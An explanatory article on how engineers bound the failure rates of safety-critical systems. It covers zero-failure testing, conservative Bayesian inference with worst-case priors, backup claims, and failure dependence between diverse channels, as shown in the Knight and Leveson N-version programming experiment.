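# Conservative reliability bounds for diverse and monitored safety-critical systems

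## What does it mean to bound a failure rate, and how far does testing go?

A safety-critical system can kill people or cause other serious harm if it fails. Examples include the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the flight controls of an airliner, and the software that drives a car. Before regulators let such a system run, they want to know how often it will fail. Engineers usually give an upper bound, for example that the system fails at most once in ten thousand occasions. A bound is conservative if, wherever the assessor lacks knowledge, the calculation uses the least favourable value that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. Many of these systems contain two differently designed components, or a working component and another that checks it, so that one can prevent harm when the other fails. Engineers developed the theory of bounds for such systems mainly for nuclear and aircraft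 protection, and now apply it to systems with machine-learned parts.

### A reactor and a car

Sizewell B is a nuclear power station in England. When something goes wrong in the reactor, its protection system must "trip" it, or bring it to a safe state. Each time the protection system must act is called a demand. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes the system as having two redundant components, or channels. One runs about 100,000 lines of software. The other is hard-wired, does much less and is far simpler. Either can trip the reactor alone, so this is a one-out-of-two system, which is safe on a demand if at least one channel acts correctly.

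The usual measure for such equipment is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use. The software channel at Sizewell B had to have a pfd no higher than 10⁻³, one failure in a thousand demands. The requirement for the whole protection system was 10⁻⁷.

A system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on its operational profile, which is the set of probabilities with which different inputs or situations occur in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

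A car works continuously, so its natural measure is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile or per hour. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers automated cars whose core driving functions rely on machine learning and which also carry a simpler safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. The driving system is the primary, and the safety subsystem is the monitor, which triggers a safe response when it classes the primary's behaviour as unsafe. A monitor can fail by not acting when it should (a missed detection) or by acting when it should not (a false alarm, such as an emergency stop on an empty road). The car's failures are measured per mile, while the monitor's are measured per demand, where each dangerous action by the primary is a demand.

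### Chance and doubt

An assessor of a protection system faces two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby illustrate with a coin of unknown bias. Whether the next toss lands heads is a matter of chance, even for somebody who knows the bias exactly. This is aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the bias itself is epistemic, and it shrinks as the tosses accumulate. For the protection system, the uncertainty about whether the next demand will cause a failure is aleatory, and the uncertainty about the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) is epistemic.

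Even if coin tosses are independent, an assessor who is unsure of the coin's bias should not treat them as independent. Suppose the assessor thinks that the coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and finds both equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is one half, as with a fair coin. But the chance of two heads in a row is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 41%, compared with 25% for a fair coin, because a head on the first toss is evidence for the 90% coin. Without this dependence in the assessor's beliefs, nobody could learn about a coin by tossing it, or about a protection system by testing it.

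If the coin landing heads means an accident, and the assessor knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 70%, then the conservative estimate of the chance of an accident on the next toss is 70%.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the pfd that a system must not exceed, and suppose the system passes n test demands without a failure, each drawn independently from the operational profile. A system whose pfd is exactly p passes one demand with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Any worse system has a smaller chance of passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ is the least favourable case among the systems that a tester would want to reject. For 95% confidence in the bound, this chance must be at most 5%:

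(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 comes from ln 0.05 = −2.996 and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, one failure during the test raises it to about 4.7.

For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the rule gives 29,956 demands. If a test rig can simulate a reactor fault and the response to it in ten minutes, that is about seven months of testing. The 10⁻⁷ figure for the whole Sizewell system requires about 30 million demands, which would take the same rig 570 years. The same algebra applies to continuous operation. A system with constant failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so bounding the rate at λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or around 340,000 years for a single machine.

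All this assumes that the system stays the same, that the test demands follow the real profile, and that the testers notice every failure. Strictly, a repair sets the count back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so the repaired version has to run for a long time before anyone can be confident in it again.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, "95% confidence" in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the bound holds with 95% probability. Suppose some of a manufacturer's products never fail and the rest have a pfd barely above a bound of 10⁻⁴. Every faultless product passes a test of 30,000 demands, and so do 5% of the faulty ones. If only one product in a hundred is faultless, then a product that has passed is faultless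 with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. If 99 in a hundred are faultless, that probability is 99.95%, although the confidence level is 95% in both cases.

To calculate the probability that the bound holds, an assessor needs to start with something like those proportions. In Bayesian inference, this starting point is the prior distribution, which describes how likely the assessor considers each possible value of the pfd before testing. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

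### Where the aircraft figure comes from, and what it would take for cars

Civil aviation has the best-known reliability requirement, no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Rushby, in *What Is Software Assurance?*, traces such requirements to the goal of having no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aeroplanes of one type. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 conditions, and each can occur at a rate of at most 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹, per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the same number by dividing an accident target, fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, among 100 failure conditions.

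So the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a single failure condition, and the target for the whole aircraft is much looser. The figure is also less demanding than it looks, because if all 100 conditions occurred at exactly that rate, we would still expect about one catastrophic failure over the life of the example fleet. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, Littlewood and Strigini estimated the chance of at least one failure from a single system at that rate to be about 0.1, and they did not think this an unreasonable requirement.

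Nobody demonstrates such a low failure rate for software by testing, though. The guideline for airborne software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical requirements for software errors, because the available methods do not give results that deserve enough confidence. It instead sets objectives for how the software is developed and checked. Rushby counts 65 objectives for software that must reach 10⁻⁷ and 66 for software that must reach 10⁻⁹, and one more objective is little reason to expect a failure rate a hundred times lower.

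For cars, the benchmark is the human driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Robotaxi fleets have since grown beyond a hundred cars, which reduces the time needed but not the mileage.

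That is the favourable case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are 20% safer than people, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. More common events take far fewer miles to bound. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show parity. The fatality claim takes so many miles because deaths are rare, and it takes more as the cars become safer.

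### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish the highest levels of reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets for this kind of equipment rarely allow for more than ten copies.

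Testing can support far stronger claims about systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly on a test rig, as some protection systems can, because the strength of the claim depends on the number of inputs tested. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, the testing time falls from a million years to about 32 if the system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems can seldom run that fast, and faster testing saves no time for a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

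Repairing faults as they are found and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long to demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Reliability improved more slowly than testing time grew because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain cause failures ever more rarely. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs and extrapolated it to the failure rate required for aircraft. By that projection, finding only the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

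Littlewood and Strigini then put the matter in Bayesian terms. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and that the assessor began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The posterior density of the rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over it gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After a thousand good hours, there is an even chance of another thousand. An assessor who wants even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours has to have watched 10⁹ hours already. (With this prior, the Bayesian probability that λ is below 3/t₀ happens to be 95%, the same number as the classical confidence level, which may be one reason why people confuse the two.)

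Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, so they ask what an assessor must believe beforehand to accept, after only 10³ hours of testing, that the program has an even chance of surviving 10⁶ hours. In their worked examples, the assessor must give it a 46% to 50% chance before the test begins, so the test adds very little confidence.

The smallest pfd that anyone can justify for software depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can pay for. The argument has sometimes been repeated as if it set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, deny having claimed this. By then, cheap computing had shifted the limit by letting engineers run very long simulated tests, though these leave doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each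 result right or wrong is correct. Requirements had also changed. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

### Claiming more than testing shows

An assessor who needs a stronger claim than the tests support can look to the system's structure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not allow assessors to assume a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, a cap known as a claim limit. A plant that needs 10⁻⁷ therefore has to rely on separate equipment as well. A second channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ would be enough if the two channels failed independently, but testing cannot determine whether they do. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together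 at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

Assessors can instead use other evidence as prior belief, such as the development method's record, formal proofs, simulation and experience with similar products. *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (Strigini, 2021) concludes that assessors of automated cars have to do this, using everything they know before road testing begins. This evidence needs to be strong, but it is often weak. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n past projects, and the assessor started from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success in the next project as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects therefore give a 92% chance, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system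 will not be reliable enough.

A Bayesian calculation also requires a complete prior distribution, but engineers can seldom defend more than part of one, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻³. Filling in the rest with a convenient mathematical curve adds unjustified assumptions. Zhao and colleagues warn that the result is highly sensitive to those assumptions when tests produce few or no failures.

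## What can be claimed when prior beliefs are only partly known?

An assessor with no strong views about a system might choose a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This prior still expresses a strong view, because it gives a 90% probability to pfds above 0.1, or more than one failure in ten demands, and only a 0.1% probability to pfds below 10⁻³. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and gives pfds below 10⁻³ a probability of 2%. Both priors belong to the Beta family, which statisticians like because updating them takes only simple arithmetic. The choice between these priors alone changes the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ from about 3,000 with the uniform prior to about 1,900 with the Jeffreys prior.

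The same thing happens when the assessor does know something about the system. Suppose two assessors have good grounds for 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, but none for saying where the other 10% lies. Both put the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴. The first spreads the 10% evenly over all higher values, and the second puts it just above 10⁻³. The system then passes 1,000 demands. For the first assessor, the probability that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³ falls to about 1 in 22,000, because nearly all the higher values would have produced failures. For the second, it falls to 1 in 23. The two results differ by a factor of almost a thousand, although the assessors agree on everything they can justify.

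### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favourable posterior result. The prior that produces this result is called the worst-case prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach for the expected pfd. The version for confidence in a bound is easier to follow, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives a full proof of it.

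Suppose the developers aimed for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most e, and the prior probability that they achieved it is t. After n independent demands without a failure, the assessor wants to claim a weaker bound b, larger than e. A system with pfd x passes all n demands with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each x by that factor. Let A be the total of these products for values of x up to b, and B the total for values above b. The posterior confidence in b is A/(A + B), and the worst-case prior makes A as small and B as large as the stated belief allows.

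The probability t has to lie somewhere between 0 and e. All of it supports the claim, but it gives the least support at e, because a system with that pfd is the least likely in this range to pass the test. The other 1 − t has to lie above e. Between e and b it would support the claim, so the worst-case prior puts none of it there. Above b it counts against the claim, and it does most damage immediately above b, because a system only slightly worse than b has the best chance of slipping through. The least possible confidence in b is therefore

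t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The worst-case prior has two points because the assessor has stated how much probability lies in each of two ranges, and each range has a single most damaging position. Spreading the probability over a range would mix that position with more favourable ones. (Strictly, the second point lies an arbitrarily small distance above b, so allowable priors approach this minimum without quite reaching it.)

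### How much testing adds

Take t = 0.9, e = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the least confidence in b is

(0.9 × 0.9048) / (0.9 × 0.9048 + 0.1 × 0.3677) = 95.7%.

With the Bayesian method, about 830 demands are enough for a 95% probability that the bound holds. The zero-failure rule needs about 3,000 demands to reach 95%, and its 95% is not a probability that the bound holds.

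CBI needs fewer demands here because the assessor starts with odds of t/(1 − t), or 9 to 1, that the claim is true. Each failure-free demand multiplies these odds by (1 − e)/(1 − b), or about 1.0009. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the starting odds. If t is 0.5, the starting odds are even and the test has to multiply them by 19, which takes 3,270 demands. In this example, CBI needs less testing than the zero-failure rule only if the prior confidence t is above about 56%.

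Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to automated cars, using the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They supposed that a manufacturer had aimed for a rate a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the manufacturer had succeeded, 69 million miles without a death would be enough for 95% confidence that the cars match human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it would take 476 million miles.

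The closer the claim comes to the developers' goal, the more testing it needs. The table gives the number of failure-free demands required for 95% confidence when e is 10⁻⁴.

| Claimed bound b | CBI, t = 0.9 | CBI, t = 0.5 | Zero-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 830 | 3,270 | 3,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,470 | 29,400 | 15,000 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 74,700 | 294,000 | 27,200 |
| 10⁻⁴ | no number is enough | no number is enough | 30,000 |

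When b equals e, the two powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at t, however long the test. The worst-case prior then puts the good systems at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the bad ones slightly above it, so testing cannot distinguish them. For a bound below e, the worst-case confidence is zero, because all of t might lie between b and e. To claim more, the assessor has to justify a further belief. One option is to state some confidence in a second, smaller pfd, but Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution. They think engineers would be more comfortable arguing that a simple, formally verified system may contain no faults at all.

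A single failure changes which prior is the worst case. A failure is unlikely if the pfd is very low, so the most damaging place for t can now be the smallest pfd that the assessor considers possible. If that is zero, the failure rules out all the favourable belief, and the least confidence in any bound below 1 is zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile for cars, because a burst tyre can kill even when the control software is perfect. With that floor and 90% prior confidence in the manufacturer's goal, a fleet that has had one death needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile with 95% confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

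### When the safety case needs a single number

The safety case for a whole plant combines the failure probabilities of many subsystems, and bounds with confidence levels attached are awkward to combine. The expected pfd is much easier to use. It is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by the assessor's probabilities, and it equals the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand.

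Bishop and colleagues came to the problem through Sizewell B, where the software channel originally had to meet a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that, because people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat a claim of only 10⁻³ as true.

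They worked out how confident "reasonably confident" has to be. If the assessor has confidence t that the pfd is at most e and can say nothing else, the worst-case prior puts t at e and the rest at 1, a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then

te + (1 − t).

This sum includes the full doubt, 1 − t, which is usually far larger than e. To treat a failure probability of 10⁻³ as true based on a belief that it is at most 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in that belief.

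Doubt still dominates when the worst outcome is much milder than certain failure. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to the dependable-computing working group IFIP WG10.4 in June 2025, used airliners as an illustration. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but that 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². Somebody who boards a new model, knowing nothing more about it, accepts a risk of up to

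0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

This is ten thousand times the certified figure. Halving the share of bad models would halve the risk, whereas improving the certified figure to 10⁻⁹ would barely change it.

Failure-free operation soon lowers the worst-case expected pfd, because a single success rules out a pfd of 1. The second point of the worst-case prior then moves to a pfd that is high enough to raise the average but low enough to be plausible given the successes so far. After n demands this pfd is close to 1/n, as long as 1/n is well above e, and for small doubts it adds roughly 0.37(1 − t)/n to the expected pfd. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor has 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. The expected pfd is then at most 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. With 90% confidence, the bound starts at 0.10 and takes 1,000 failure-free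 demands to fall to 0.00054. The bound never falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴, which Bishop and colleagues consider too conservative, since a real expert would come to believe in a smaller pfd after a very long run of successes.

### Backup claims

Strigini's talk, on joint work with Bishop and Povyakalo, also covered how an assessor can address the doubt before operation begins. Safety analyses often contain evidence for a backup claim that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong. This evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini argues that they are right.

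The arithmetic bears this out. With 90% confidence in 10⁻⁷ and no backup, the remaining 10% has to go at 1, and the bound on the risk of the first mission is 0.1. If the assessor is certain of the backup figure of 10⁻⁴, the bound falls to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Backup claims can also be wrong. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the conservative assumption is that the probability is 1 in the remaining 1% of cases, and the bound rises to 0.01. A much weaker backup claim of 10⁻², held with 99.99% confidence, gives a better bound of about 0.001. In early operation, a modest claim that is almost certainly true can therefore be more useful than a stronger but less certain one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, likewise conclude that fall-back arguments for even modest levels of safety improve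 the bounds that an operator can claim early on.

Strigini notes that a backup claim stops helping once accident-free operation has ruled out the high accident probabilities that the claim excluded. After n accident-free missions, the worst-case accident probability is near 1/n, so a backup claim of 10⁻⁴ is useful for roughly the first 10,000 missions.

### Any number of beliefs

Main and backup claims together divide the possible pfds into several ranges, each with its own probability. Until recently, researchers solved Bayesian inference problems of this kind one at a time, often with methods devised for each problem. Salako and Muhammad proved a general theorem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (November 2025). For any number of ranges and any record of successes and failures, the theorem gives the lowest possible probability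 that the software will handle its next m demands correctly.

The worst-case prior again puts the whole probability of each range at a single point. If there have been no failures, one critical pfd, c, does the most damage: a lower pfd threatens the future demands less, and a higher one would probably have shown up in the test. Ranges below c have their probability at their upper end, ranges above c have it at their lower end, and the range that contains c has it at c itself. After n successes, the least probability of handling the next m demands is

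(1 − c)ᵐ × (m + n)/n,

and only one value of c is consistent with both this equation and the prior it produces. An assessor can therefore find the answer by solving for c, without searching through all the allowable priors.

Failures add a second critical value, below the observed failure frequency. The worst-case prior puts the probability of any range that lies below this value at the range's lower end, where the failures reduce it most. After a failure, the assessor also needs at least three ranges. With only two, the worst-case prior puts the lower range's probability at a failure probability of 0, which the failure rules out, and the upper range's at 1. The lower bound on the probability of future success is then zero, however many successes there have been.

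As the assessor divides the pfds into more and narrower ranges, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer for a complete prior. Comparing the two shows how much the ordinary answer depends on the prior's detailed shape. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be about 99% sure that the system will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities it gives to pfds up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Without the prior's shape within each range, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence, over 42,000 more.

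### Conservative for one claim only

Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism is "relative, not absolute". A prior that is the worst case for a particular claim, set of beliefs, statistical model and body of data may be optimistic if any of these changes.

Suppose the assessor from the worked example, with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴, has seen only 100 failure-free demands. For confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, the worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 10⁻³, and the confidence is at least 90.8%. For the expected pfd, the worst-case prior puts that 10% near 10⁻², and the expected pfd is at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. Using the first prior to calculate the expected pfd gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. Using the second prior to calculate the confidence gives 96.2%, which is too high. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars and point out that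 such errors are always optimistic. Reusing a worst-case figure, rather than a worst-case prior, can instead be too pessimistic. If an assessor predicts survival over m future demands by raising one minus the worst-case expected pfd to the power m, the answer is safe but lower than necessary. Bishop and colleagues would instead look for the prior that gives the lowest probability of survival.

Statisticians have worked with sets of priors for decades. In robust Bayesian analysis, they calculate the lowest and highest posterior values over the set, and use the gap to judge how much the choice of prior matters. In the worked example with 1,000 demands, the confidence in 10⁻³ ranges from 95.7% to 100%, reaching the top value if all the doubtful probability lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. A narrow gap shows that the missing beliefs hardly matter, even if both ends are too low for the system to be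 acceptable. A safety assessor who uses CBI, by contrast, needs only the unfavourable end, to check whether the system would be acceptable even there. Researchers in imprecise probability treat the set of distributions itself as the description of somebody's beliefs, and also allow ranges for the stated probabilities. Salako and Muhammad suggest bringing such ranges into CBI, so that an assessor could say "between 85% and 95%" instead of 90%. This is easy in the basic formula because the least confidence rises with t, so the assessor can use the lower figure.

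### Whose beliefs are these?

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, objected that their own results allowed priors no engineer would hold, such as a belief that the pfd is either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just above 10⁻³. They thought an assessor could reasonably give a program a 50% chance of having no faults, but could not normally say that, if it has faults, there is a 20% chance that its pfd is exactly 0.1234. They proposed removing such priors from the set before testing starts, and then taking the worst of those that remain.

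In one of their examples, the assessor gives a program a 90% chance of being fault-free, a 5% chance of having a probability of failure on demand between 0 and 10⁻³, and a 5% chance of something worse. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the probability that the program is fault-free is at least 94.7% if every prior consistent with these beliefs is allowed. If the part of the prior above zero must be a Beta curve with a single peak, this minimum rises to 99.3%. Nearly all of the gain comes from requiring a single peak, since Beta curves that rise at both ends are just as smooth but give only 94.8%. Banning priors that put probability on isolated points achieves little by itself, because a smooth curve can concentrate arbitrarily tightly around the same points. Zhao and colleagues concede that a regulator might reasonably reject a Beta curve as too restrictive, so excluding priors in this way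 brings back some of the original problem.

Salako and Muhammad answer the objection differently. They treat the stated constraints as the assessor's beliefs, and the worst-case prior as only the prior that gives the lowest confidence. This seems right about the bound's validity. Anyone who holds the stated beliefs, whatever else they believe, must have at least the calculated confidence, provided that the model of the tests is right, including its assumption that their outcomes are independent. But the objection shows that the bound can be much weaker than the assessor's full knowledge would justify.

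The complaint that the stated beliefs are also guesses is harder to answer. In the worked example, 1,000 failure-free demands raise a prior confidence of 90% to 95.7%, 80% to 90.8%, and 50% to 71.1%. The test multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety argument cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and that assessors should look separately at the positive support for it, the negative perspective and the remaining doubts.

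CBI cannot make t credible, but it reduces the guesswork to one or two numbers that a regulator can challenge. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long operation. The assessor would lower that fraction if the records were doubtful and raise it after failure-free simulation. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) want companies and regulators to study how often, and how badly, accepted safety claims have been wrong. In a 2025 talk, Strigini promised a report on one source of such evidence, the Airworthiness Directives with which aviation authorities order that unsafe conditions in aircraft be corrected.

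Records of this kind might support a prior confidence of 90%, or even 99%, but are unlikely to support the 99.91% needed to treat 10⁻³ as true without any testing. By the zero-failure rule, an assessor would need records of more than 3,000 comparable systems, none with a wrong claim, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 9 claims in 10,000 are wrong.

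## Can the failure probabilities of two diverse channels be multiplied?

Suppose an assessor has good evidence that each of two differently designed channels has a pfd of 10⁻³. A one-out-of-two system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. The probability of this is the probability that channel A fails, multiplied by the probability that channel B fails given that A has failed. Multiplying the two pfds to get 10⁻⁶ is therefore correct only if B is as reliable on the demands where A fails as on all the others.

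Now suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. But if A has failed, the demand must be hard, so B fails on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. Even if the channels fail independently among the hard demands, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying their pfds.

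### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output. Its early proponents assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. The task, from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

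Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already run on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is 100 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

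Some pairs did much worse than that. In a million cases, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 joint failures. But version 20 failed on all 323 cases where version 8 failed, so a one-out-of-two system built from them would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero to decide whether three points lie on a line, and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

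Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that the programmers were students, the programs were small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the development process lacked discipline. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had also used students and small programs. UCLA had counted identical faults but had not tested for independence, and different faults can also cause failures on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 cases, whose developers had used a method close to UCLA's. The NASA group, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

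The criticisms are a good reason not to apply the experiment's factor of ten to a reactor, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they studied. But an assessor who multiplies the channels' failure probabilities needs positive evidence that the channels fail independently, and the criticisms don't provide it. Such experiments were long rare because writing many versions was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that they have resumed now that AI can write programs cheaply.

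The same data also show that diversity helps. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Knight and Leveson examined every two-out-of-three voting system that the 27 programs could form. On average, these systems were ten times as reliable as the single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why independent development is not enough

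*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if the teams that wrote them never had any contact. It considers all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and defines the difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. It models each development project as drawing one program at random from this population, and two projects are independent if their draws are independent.

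On a particular demand x, two independently developed programs both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation, the demand X is itself random and follows the operational profile. Averaging over the demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term on the right is the product of the two pfds. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all demands are equally difficult. On average, therefore, the probability that independently developed programs fail together is higher than the product. In the example with 1% hard demands, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the variance accounts for almost all of the joint pfd.

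If two programs, A and B, are developed independently, then A's failure on a known demand gives no information about whether B fails on it. For the programs to fail independently, the same would have to hold when we don't know what the demand is. But in that case A's failure is evidence that the demand is hard, just as a head is evidence that a coin of unknown bias favours heads, so B is more likely to fail too.

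Dependence can matter a great deal even if no demand is very difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs with an average pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, in which no demand causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. With the difficulties Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that level takes seventeen programs.

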